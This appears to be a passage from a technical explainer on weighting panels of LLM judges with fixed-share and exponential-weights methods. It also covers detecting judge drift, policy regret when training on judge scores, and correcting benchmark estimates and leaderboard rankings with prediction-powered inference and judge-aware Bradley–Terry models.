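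The company doesn't need to know when the changes happened, because the bound covers every possible set of dates. Koolen and de Rooij also extend their results to other mixable losses. For squared loss with the ordinary weighted average and a learning rate of 1/2, the limit doubles to 38.5.

### Choosing the sharing rate

The company rarely knows how many changes to expect. The table shows the log-loss limit for five judges and 1,000 answers.

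| Sharing rate | No changes | Two changes | Ten changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.7 | 23.3 | 109.9 |
| 0.002 | 3.6 | 19.3 | 81.8 |
| 0.01 | 11.7 | 24.1 | 73.7 |
| 0.05 | 52.9 | 62.0 | 98.4 |

Setting the switching rate too high adds a little loss on every answer, so the penalty grows in proportion to the number of answers, while setting it too low increases the loss at each change. Koolen and de Rooij describe methods that learn the rate from the data or reduce it over time.

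A simpler option is to run all four versions of fixed share and combine their scores with ordinary exponential weights. This adds at most ln 4, or about 1.4, to the limit for whichever version turns out best. The limit would then be 20.7 with two changes and 75.1 with ten.

A *sliding window* is another way to forget old losses. With a window of 200 labels, each judge's weight depends only on its losses on the latest 200 labelled answers. In the earlier example, B would overtake C about 67 labels after the update. But each loss eventually drops out of the total, so the terms in the regret proof no longer cancel and the proof's bound doesn't apply.

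Restarting from equal weights every 200 labels keeps a guarantee. Regret in each block is at most ln 5, so the total over 1,000 answers is at most 8.0 against the best judge in each block. But every restart discards the learned weights, even if nothing has changed.

### Judges that are sometimes missing

A judge may be unavailable for a day, or it may grade only billing questions. The method can handle an abstaining judge by using the combined score of the judges that did report as its probability.

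For example, suppose judges A, B and C have weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, and A abstains. B gives an answer a 90% chance of passing and C gives it 40%. The method rescales B's and C's weights to 60% and 40%, so the combined score is 70%. It also records 70% as A's score, which leaves A's weight at 50% whatever the human verdict is.

On the answers where A abstains, A and the combined score have equal losses, which cancel in the regret. The usual proof therefore limits the regret against A to ln N on the answers A grades.

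This also works well when a provider announces a new version of a judge. The company can treat the new version as a sixth expert that has abstained until now. It starts with one sixth of the weight, and the regret against it from then on is at most ln 6, or about 1.8. If the provider withdraws the old version, the old version starts abstaining. Fixed share is still useful for unannounced changes.

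### Evidence on drifting judges

A fixed judge can also become less reliable when the stream of cases changes. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) calls this loss of agreement with the intended human standard *judge drift*. The paper tested methods that repeatedly revise a judge's prompt using human ratings. Each test stream contained 500 turns from German and English shopping conversations, and the mix of ratings changed abruptly after turn 214.

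Immediately after the shift, all 12 combinations of judge and revision method performed worse than before relative to a judge whose prompt never changed. By the end, all 12 were again ahead of that judge, but most by less than before the shift.

The table shows the average error of a GPT-5.4-nano judge on one type of stream, with ratings from 1 to 5. GEPA and SIMBA are methods that use a language model to improve prompts.

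| Revision method | Before the shift | Just after it | After the next scheduled revision | End of the stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the scoring rubric | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| SIMBA, then rewriting the rubric | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| GEPA, then choosing examples | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

A different method became the best just after the shift, and the lead changed again before the end, which is the pattern fixed share is designed for. Switching between the last two methods at the right times would have reduced total error by about 17 over the final 337 turns, compared with using SIMBA and the rubric throughout.

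Theory doesn't guarantee that saving, though. Absolute error lacks the curvature that allows tighter regret bounds for squared loss, and with six methods, two changes and 500 turns on this rating scale, the upper bound on regret is about 270. Kleinkop and colleagues tested single judges rather than weighted panels, and they received human ratings immediately, whereas delayed ratings would have slowed the recovery.

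Another approach triggered a revision when the average error over a sliding window became too high. Compared with a fixed schedule, a window of 20 ratings with a sensitive threshold reduced the overall error from 0.59 to 0.49 for GEPA and from 0.53 to 0.47 for rewriting the rubric. A window of 50 with a less sensitive threshold gave errors of 0.54 and 0.56, respectively. Reacting faster helped here but required more revisions.

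Following the best judge in each period may still be worse than combining several. In *Collective Intelligence in Decision-Making with Non-Stationary Experts*, Abels, Trianni and colleagues (2025) make this criticism of earlier methods for experts whose skill changes. Their method, CORVAL, combines several experts and adapts as their skill changes. They report that it can outperform both the best single expert and previous approaches. They tested it on a range of changing decision problems, including active learning, but not on panels of language-model judges.

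The company can also run fixed share over blends of the judges. With eleven fixed blends of two judges, 1,000 answers and two changes, the log-loss limit is 21.6. This approach also allows for a change in how the judges' errors are related, which could change the best blend even if neither judge's average loss changed.

### Finding out what changed

If the combined score falls, either the chatbot or a judge may have changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) distinguishes the two cases using *anchors*, a fixed set of human-labeled items that the current judge regularly regrades. A change in the chatbot can't affect these items, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels changes, the judge must have changed.

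Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge without signaling the change to the monitoring system, which identified a judge change in all 60 runs. With a stricter grading prompt, it did so in 110 of 120 runs. A common alternative repeats an ordinary statistical test at the 5% level after every new observation. It raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing changed, because each repetition is another chance of a false alarm. Li's test limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however often the company checks it.

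Anchors would also help set the weights. A new version of judge C can grade 500 old labelled answers in a few hours, and the company can use the resulting losses to choose the new version's starting weight. This requires no new human labels, but it doesn't test whether the new version grades the chatbot's latest answers well.

### When a model learns from the combined score

Suppose the company now trains its chatbot on the combined score, so that answers with higher scores become more likely. The weights then influence which answers the judges grade next, but the regret bound still holds.

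However, the bound compares the combined score with judge A on answers from a chatbot trained on the combined score. If the company had trained the chatbot on A's score instead, it would have given different answers, so the bound no longer compares the combined score with what would have happened if the company had used A.

*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) defines *policy regret*, which accounts for the models' reaction to the score. Policy regret against judge A is the combined score's total loss minus the total loss the company would have had if it had used A from the start, on the answers the models would then have given. Ordinary regret uses A's loss on the answers the models actually gave.

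For example, suppose the combined score has a total log loss of 601 on 1,000 answers and A has 600, so the ordinary regret is 1. A chatbot trained on A's score might have given answers on which A's loss was 400, which would make the policy regret 201, or answers on which it was 800, which would make the policy regret −199. The company's records are the same in both cases, so the company can't tell from them which is true.

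Arora and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee low policy regret if losses can depend on all past choices. In their example, one particular first choice causes a loss of 1 in every later round, whatever the method does next, and any other first choice causes no loss. Ordinary regret is zero in both cases, because changing a single later choice would make no difference. But a method that makes the bad first choice with probability p has policy regret proportional to pT over T rounds.

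Human labels for every judge don't remove this problem. They show each judge's loss on the answers the model gave, but not the answers it would have given under a different score. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) therefore studies policy regret both when the learner sees every expert's loss and when it sees only one.

Guarantees are possible if the environment reacts only to the last few choices. Arora and colleagues keep the same choice for a batch of rounds and then update the method with the batch's average loss. If the method's ordinary regret grows as √T, the batched version's policy regret grows as T^(2/3).

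A continuously trained chatbot doesn't fit this assumption well, because early training can affect all its later answers. Retraining from the same starting model each time would limit the memory, but each training run would then count as one round. With three candidate scores and 12 training runs, the ordinary regret bound that Arora and colleagues use for a standard bandit method is 16.6, which is useless at this scale because the total loss can't exceed 12.

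Another problem with using these losses to choose a training score is that they measure how well the score predicts human verdicts, not how good the answers are. If every answer were bad and the judges confidently failed them all, the log loss would be close to zero. So a low loss isn't evidence that training has improved the chatbot.

### One judge against five in EvoLM

*EVOLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) compared one judge with several five-judge combinations as a source of training scores. Its model, based on Qwen3-8B, learns both to answer questions and to write *rubrics*, lists of grading criteria. A small judge that doesn't change during training grades each answer against the rubric. The model learns to write rubrics that help the judge prefer the model's recent answers to its older ones, so the process uses no human labels.

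The single judge was Qwen3-1.7B, and the panel added four other small models. The table shows how accurately Qwen3-1.7B graded two benchmarks with the resulting rubrics, and the trained model's average performance on twelve other benchmarks.

| Source of training scores | RewardBench 2 | JudgeBench | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 46.0% | 44.4% | 69.3% |
| Average score | 37.9% | 29.4% | 67.3% |
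| Majority vote | 42.7% | 43.8% | 66.2% |
| Votes with a penalty for disagreement | 45.7% | 50.4% | 67.7% |
| Average score gap and rubric format | 46.2% | 49.3% | 66.4% |
| The same with a reward for agreement | 45.1% | 45.7% | 66.2% |

The single judge produced the best model, which is good evidence that adding judges doesn't automatically improve training. Li and colleagues suggest that the added judges used the scoring scale differently, which made good and bad answers harder to tell apart.

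The result is weaker evidence that one judge is generally better than five. The best combination was only 1.6 percentage points behind, and changing other settings, such as how often training alternated between answers and rubrics, moved the average by a similar amount. The whole gap comes from two benchmarks, one on programming and one on reasoning; on the other ten, the best combination was slightly ahead on average.

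The comparison also doesn't test learned weights, since every combination followed a fixed rule. Exponential weighting might have favored Qwen3-1.7B if human labels had shown that it graded best, but nobody collected such labels. The experiment changed more than the weights, because four new judges were added to the panel and the rubric writer adapted to them.

Even with labels, grading accuracy on a fixed set of answers can be a poor guide to what a model will learn from a score. Choosing by accuracy on JudgeBench would have favored the votes with a penalty for disagreement, and choosing by RewardBench 2 would have narrowly favored the average score gap, but neither method produced the best model. In a separate comparison, a conventional reward model scored 86.4% on RewardBench 2 but produced a model that averaged only 59.7%.

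To compare training scores directly, the company can train one copy of the chatbot on each candidate score, starting from the same model, and ask human raters to grade fresh answers without knowing which copy wrote them. If 84% of one copy's answers pass and 80% of the other's do, the company needs about 700 labels per copy for the 95% interval for the difference to exclude zero. That is expensive, so the company can test only a few candidates, such as the combined score, the plain average and the best single judge.

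## Can the combined score be used to report results or rank models?

A company that compares two chatbots needs an accurate average score for each. The regret bound doesn't guarantee this, because it limits the total loss across individual answers.

Suppose human raters would pass 78% of model X's answers and 82% of model Y's. The combined score is on average 0.05 too high for X and 0.05 too low for Y, so the company reports 83% for X and 77% for Y and picks X, the worse model. The two biases shift the difference between the models by 0.10, but they add only 0.0025 (0.05²) to the average squared loss.

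The regret bound allows an error of this size. With five judges and 1,000 labels, the bound under squared loss is 3.2 in total, or 0.0032 per answer. An expert that made the same predictions without the bias would have a total loss only 2.5 lower over the 1,000 labels, so exponential weights would give it just 3.5 times the biased expert's weight. If every expert has the bias, more labels don't reduce it.

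### Why the bias differs between models

A bias that is the same for every model does not affect the ranking. But even a judge with fixed error rates has a different bias for each model, because the models differ in how many good answers they give. A judge that passes 95% of good answers and half of the bad ones would score X at 85.1% and Y at 86.9%. The order is still right, but the gap shrinks from 4 points to 1.8. The order can reverse when the error rates depend on the model, for example because a judge is more likely to pass answers in the style of its own developer's models.

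A judge can agree closely with human raters and still give biased scores. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge that agrees with the reference labels 90% of the time can over- or underestimate a model's score by up to 10 points. Without further assumptions, it can reliably rank only models whose true scores differ by more than 20 points. Reliably ranking two models that are two points apart would require more than 99% agreement on both.

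A ranking can reverse completely when the judge's own answers serve as the answer key. Suppose several models answer yes-or-no questions, and every model is right wherever the judge is right. The models then differ only on questions that the judge gets wrong. A correct answer to one of those questions counts as a mistake, so the best model comes last. Real models don't fit this pattern exactly, but the order of the ten best models on the exam benchmark MMLU changed considerably when Llama-3 70B's answers, which were 79% accurate, replaced the answer key.

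### Scores that depend on the order of the run

Another problem is that online weights change while the company is grading. Suppose X and Y are equally good, and judge A gives both an average score of 0.85 while judge C gives both 0.75. The company grades X first, when A has 70% of the weight, and X scores 0.82. By the time it grades Y, C has 80% of the weight, and Y scores 0.77. If the company had graded Y first, Y would have scored higher.

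One remedy is to have both models answer each prompt and score both answers with the same weights, before any new label changes those weights. The difference in this example would then be zero, however the weights changed. The order of the prompts can still affect the result a little. If A scores X higher on billing questions and those come early, A's scores count for more than they would have later. A model that joins the comparison next month also has to be scored with the weights the company recorded for each prompt.

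The other remedy is to learn the weights in an earlier run and freeze them before the final one. The order of the answers then has no effect, and anyone with the judges' verdicts can recompute the scores. But frozen weights can't adjust if a provider updates a judge during the run. Freezing suits a published benchmark, whose scores people compare over months, while shared weights are better for a continuing comparison of two chatbots. Neither remedy removes the 0.05 bias in X's favour.

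*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much variance changing weights add to a score, although its weights apply to people rather than judges. Gemini-3-Flash graded travel plans for groups of two to eight travellers. For each plan, it gave every traveller a weight and estimated how satisfied they would be. The researchers reworded each plan without changing its content, so any change in its score was noise. They then recomputed the scores from the same satisfaction estimates with equal weights.

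With the judge's own weights, the variance was 1.58 times as large for groups of eight travellers as for groups of two. With equal weights, it was 1.20 times as large. For groups of eight, the variance was 0.96 with the judge's own weights and 0.72 with equal weights.

Unstable weights may not explain all of that gap, because equal weights also change how much each traveller counts on average. In a second measurement, which compared each weight with its own average across the rewordings, the instability accounted for only about 5% of the variance. For groups of eight, it still moved a plan's score by 14% of the typical spread on average, and by 38% or more in one case in twenty.

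The same arithmetic applies to a panel, where shifting weight between judges changes the score in proportion to their disagreement. In the example with A and C, half of the weight moved between judges that differ by 0.10, so the score changed by 0.05. A company that stores every judge's verdict can run this check by recomputing its scores with equal or frozen weights.

### Correcting the average with human labels

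*Prediction-powered inference* (Angelopoulos et al., 2023) uses a random sample of human labels to remove the bias. Suppose model X has given 10,000 answers, and human raters check a random 500 of them.

1. Average the combined score over all 10,000 answers. This gives 0.83.
2. For each of the 500 labelled answers, subtract the combined score from the human label, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The average of these differences is −0.05.
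3. Add the two numbers. The corrected pass rate is 0.78.

The correction works because the 500 answers are a random sample, so their average difference estimates the average difference over all the answers. It doesn't matter why the combined score is wrong. The example leaves out sampling error, which the company also has to report.

The sampling error depends on how well the combined score predicts individual labels. If the human-minus-combined differences have a variance of 0.10, the 95% interval for X is about ±2.8 percentage points. The 500 human labels alone would give ±3.6 points, and matching the corrected estimate without the combined score would take about 860 labels. A low loss is still useful for reporting because it reduces the number of human labels the company needs.

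The company must correct Y's score with labels for Y's own answers, because the bias differs between models. With another 500 labels and the same variance, Y's lead would be about 4 ± 3.9 points. The corrected scores put the models in the right order, but Y's lead is only just larger than the sampling error.

If the combined score is a poor predictor of the human labels, this correction can give a less precise estimate than the labels alone. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the combined score by a constant λ in both averages. Setting λ = 1 gives the basic method, and setting λ = 0 uses only the human labels. The best λ depends on how strongly the combined score varies with the human labels. The estimate is unbiased for any λ that the company fixes in advance.

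### Why changing weights don't bias the corrected average

The correction also works with online weights. For each item, let p be the combined score, y the verdict a human would give, and s the probability of asking for that verdict. The item's corrected value is p if nobody labels it and p + (y − p) / s if somebody does.

Suppose the combined score p is 0.9, the human would fail the answer (y = 0), and s is 5%. The corrected value is 0.9 with probability 95% and 0.9 − 0.9 / 0.05 = −17.1 with probability 5%. Its expected value is 0.855 − 0.855 = 0, which matches the human verdict. The expected value equals y for any p, so the average of the corrected values is an unbiased estimate of the average human verdict.

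This requires that the company know s and that the weights behind p use only labels from earlier items. s can depend on earlier labels and on the judges' verdicts, but not on the item's own human label. Exponential weights always meets the second condition because it computes each score before the item's label arrives. If both conditions hold, the result stays unbiased however the judges drift or the weights change, although worse predictions make it noisier. The order of the answers then affects only the sampling error.

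Recomputing old scores with the final weights would break the second condition. In the extreme case, an expert memorises every label it has seen. Its scores match the human verdicts on all the labelled answers, so the average difference is zero and the correction does nothing, even if its scores for the other 9,500 answers are badly biased.

*Active Statistical Inference* (2024) develops a sequential version of this method, in which both the predictor and the labelling probabilities change as labels arrive. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) proves that a related estimate is unbiased at every sample size. The method draws one item at a time from a fixed pool and uses the human labels directly for items that already have them.

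Valid confidence intervals require more than an unbiased estimate, because the errors on different items are no longer independent. Each error still averages to zero given everything before it, so the running total of errors is a *martingale*. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) uses a central limit theorem for martingales to justify the usual intervals. The theorem requires that the variance stabilize as items accumulate and that no small group of items dominate the total.

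That last condition may fail when labelling probabilities are very small. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, consider a developer who wants to know whether a new version of a model is more accurate than the old one. Each prompt has an outcome of 1 if only the new version is right, −1 if only the old one is, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the judge is 99% sure that the outcome is 1, and the developer therefore labels the prompt with a probability of 1%. If the outcome is −1, the correction for that prompt is nearly −200.

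Their method sets a minimum probability of labelling each prompt, in proportion to how far the outcome could fall below the judge's prediction. It also lets the developer stop as soon as the evidence is conclusive, while keeping the probability of a wrong decision below a chosen limit. A common alternative, which mostly labels prompts the judge is unsure about, needed more labels as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%. This is another reason to label some of the answers on which a panel's judges all agree.

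### Tests with noisy judges

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared these corrections with the Rogan–Gladen estimator, an older correction from epidemiology. It uses labelled items to estimate the judge's two error rates, then solves for the true pass rate. For example, if a judge passes 95% of good answers, 50% of bad ones and 86% of all answers, the estimated true pass rate is (0.86 − 0.50) / (0.95 − 0.50), or 80%. When the judge is little better than chance, the denominator is close to zero, so small errors in the estimated error rates cause large errors in the result. Chen and colleagues prove that, with many items, this estimator is always less precise than basic prediction-powered inference unless the judge is perfect.

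They then used human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' responses. Claude Opus 4 faced three other models in 414 to 494 comparisons each, and GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 were the judges. They treated a random 10% of the votes as known, computed a 90% interval for Claude's win rate, and repeated this 1,000 times with different samples.

| Method | How often the interval contained the true win rate | Average width |
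|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts alone | From 0% to nearly 100%, depending on judge and opponent | – |
| Rogan–Gladen | 100% | 0.76 to 0.96 |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | Slightly above 90% | 0.35 to 0.44 |
| PPI++ | About 90% | 0.27 to 0.30 |

The judge's verdicts alone worked only where its errors happened to cancel out. The interval never contained the true rate for GPT-4o-mini with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the opponent, or for either judge with Qwen3-235B as the opponent.

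The experiment is good evidence that the correction restores valid confidence intervals, but not that these judges reduced the number of human labels needed. Each sample contained only 41 to 49 human votes, and the textbook interval from those votes alone would be 0.23 to 0.26 wide, slightly narrower than PPI++'s, because the judges were too weak to help. Chen and colleagues also tested judges one at a time and left the weighting of several to future work, so the support for correcting a panel's combined score comes from the general theory.

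### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on how many human labels a judge can save. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's pass-or-fail verdicts and the human labels. An unbiased method that uses only the verdicts and a random sample of n labels can give an estimate at most as precise as n / (1 − ρ²) labels would give without the judge, however many unlabelled answers the judge grades. At a correlation of 0.6, 500 labels with the judge are equivalent to at most 781 without it. If better weights raised the correlation to 0.7, the limit would rise to 980.

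Their main theorem is that if a judge agrees with the reference labels no more often than the model it grades is right, ρ² is at most 0.5, so the judge can save at most half of the labels. A similar limit holds for prediction-powered inference with scores between 0 and 1, so it applies to a panel's combined score. In the earlier comparison of two trained chatbots, which needed about 700 labels per copy, the company would still need at least 350 per copy.

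A judge that is more accurate than the model can save more human labels, but it often doesn't. When 80% of answers are good, the judge that passes 95% of good answers and half of the bad ones is right 86% of the time. Its squared correlation with the human labels is only 0.27, so 500 labels combined with the judge's scores give at most the precision of 684 labels alone. If a model is right 95% of the time, a judge that passes every answer agrees with the human labels 95% of the time but saves no labels.

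In tests on MMLU and the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench, the factor stayed below two except when strong models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of hard verdicts helped in every case, and raised the factor slightly above two for Llama-3 70B. The theorem doesn't depend on these models, which are now old. Dorner and colleagues point out that larger savings are possible when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when the company has enough data to train a specialised judge.

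The relevant correlation also depends on what the company wants to measure. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores over all responses to 5,000 prompts, but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Much of the overall correlation came from differences in prompt difficulty, which cancel out when two models answer the same prompts. By Dorner and colleagues' formula, a correlation of 0.47 can make a set of labels as informative as one up to 1.28 times as large, while a correlation of 0.27 raises this to at most 1.08 times. A score can therefore help estimate one model's average but add almost nothing to a comparison of two models.

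### Ranking from comparisons that depend on earlier votes

Public leaderboards usually use the *Bradley–Terry model*, which estimates a strength βᵢ for each model i, so that model i beats model j with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−(βᵢ − βⱼ))). Human votes are so scarce that the true rank of the top-ranked model on Arena's mathematics leaderboard in October 2026 could have been anywhere from 1 to 29. Platforms therefore choose pairs based on earlier votes, for example by comparing the leading models more often.

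The platform's choice of pairs can bias the ranking. The Bradley–Terry model is only an approximation, since one model may be better at programming and another at writing. The fitted strengths are a compromise between pairs, and pairs with more votes influence them more. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) solves this by dividing each vote's contribution by the probability that the platform chose that pair. Its method, PP-Rank, also adds the judge's predictions and corrects them with the human votes, as in prediction-powered inference.

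The test of PP-Rank used ten models, with the average score of ten judges as the prediction. Each of 1,000 trials had 10,000 votes and another 30,000 prompts that only the judges had graded. For each method, the table shows how often 90% intervals contained the true difference in strength between the pair of models on which that method did worst. The last column compares PP-Rank's mean squared error with that of the votes alone, weighted the same way.

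| How the platform chose pairs | Judges alone | PPI++ | Votes alone, weighted | PP-Rank | PP-Rank's reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly among the top five | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 36% |
| Mostly models with similar strengths | 0% | 0% | 87% | 88% | 33% |
| Arena's 2024 rule | 0% | 86% | 88% | 87% | 30% |
| Variant of Arena's 2025 rule | 0% | 17% | 88% | 88% | 34% |

PPI++ failed because it assumes that the platform chose pairs without looking at earlier votes. It did well only under the 2024 rule, which chose all pairs about equally often. The 36% reduction is equivalent to having about 1.6 times as many votes, which is within the twofold limit. In a separate test with 200 trials, the platform concentrated on finding the best model. PP-Rank identified it with confidence in 74% of trials, compared with 52% for the weighted votes alone.

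The votes in these tests came from a reward model (a model trained to predict human preferences) rather than from people. It may share more of the judges' tendencies than people do, so the gains could be smaller with human voters. The coverage results depend less on the source of the votes, because the correction doesn't require the judges to be accurate.

A good judge can also let the platform compare expensive models less often. In a simulation with four models, PP-Rank matched the precision of the votes alone at 53% lower cost with a perfect judge. The saving was 14% with a judge halfway between perfect and uninformative, and 0.2% with an uninformative one. But Sargent and colleagues prove that if the platform lets the probability of choosing a pair shrink to zero, and voters' verdicts vary, estimates for that pair improve more slowly than usual, however good the judge is.

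### Rankings that pool unequal judges

Some leaderboards use no human votes and pool comparisons from several judges. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, show that this can go wrong when the judges differ in skill. Like Ahn's model for ratings, theirs gives each judge k a sharpness γₖ. It assumes that judge k prefers model i to model j with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−γₖ(sᵢ − sⱼ))), where sᵢ and sⱼ are the two models' qualities. The method estimates the qualities and sharpnesses together from the judges' comparisons alone.

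The ordinary Bradley–Terry model can't represent a mixture of such judges. Suppose three models have qualities of 2, 1 and 0, and half of the comparisons come from a judge with γ = 3 and half from one with γ = 0.2. Each model beats the next one 75% of the time, which implies a Bradley–Terry gap of 1.1. The gap between the first and third should then be 2.2, but the first beats the third only 80% of the time, which implies a gap of 1.4. No set of strengths fits all three win rates, and collecting more comparisons doesn't remove the error.

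The confidence intervals still shrink as comparisons are added. If an estimate has a bias of 0.05 and a standard error of 0.10, its 95% interval contains the true value 92% of the time. With 100 times as many comparisons and the same bias, the standard error falls to 0.01 and the interval contains the true value about 0.1% of the time. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, with 500 datasets per setting, the pooled model's intervals missed the true qualities more often as the data grew, while the judge-aware model's intervals still contained them close to 95% of the time.

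In those simulations, the bias distorts the gaps between models more than their order. Every simulated judge prefers the better model more often than not, and each judge compares every pair equally often on average, so with enough data the order in the pooled ranking is also correct. The order is more likely to be wrong when some judges see certain pairs more often than others.

On Chatbot Arena data with 20 older models and ten judges, the judge-aware ranking had a rank correlation of 0.996 with a ranking from human votes, compared with 0.970 for the pooled ranking. The judge-aware ranking put GPT-4 first, while the pooled ranking put it third. But GPT-4's estimated quality was 0.728 and Claude-v1's was 0.725, with intervals more than 0.4 wide, so GPT-4's first place is only weak evidence that it is better than Claude-v1.

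The judge-aware model corrects for differences in sharpness, but like the other methods that use only the judges' verdicts, it treats a preference shared by every judge as quality. The company could weight the judges' verdicts on each prompt by their estimated sharpness, then correct the result with randomly chosen human comparisons, as PP-Rank does.
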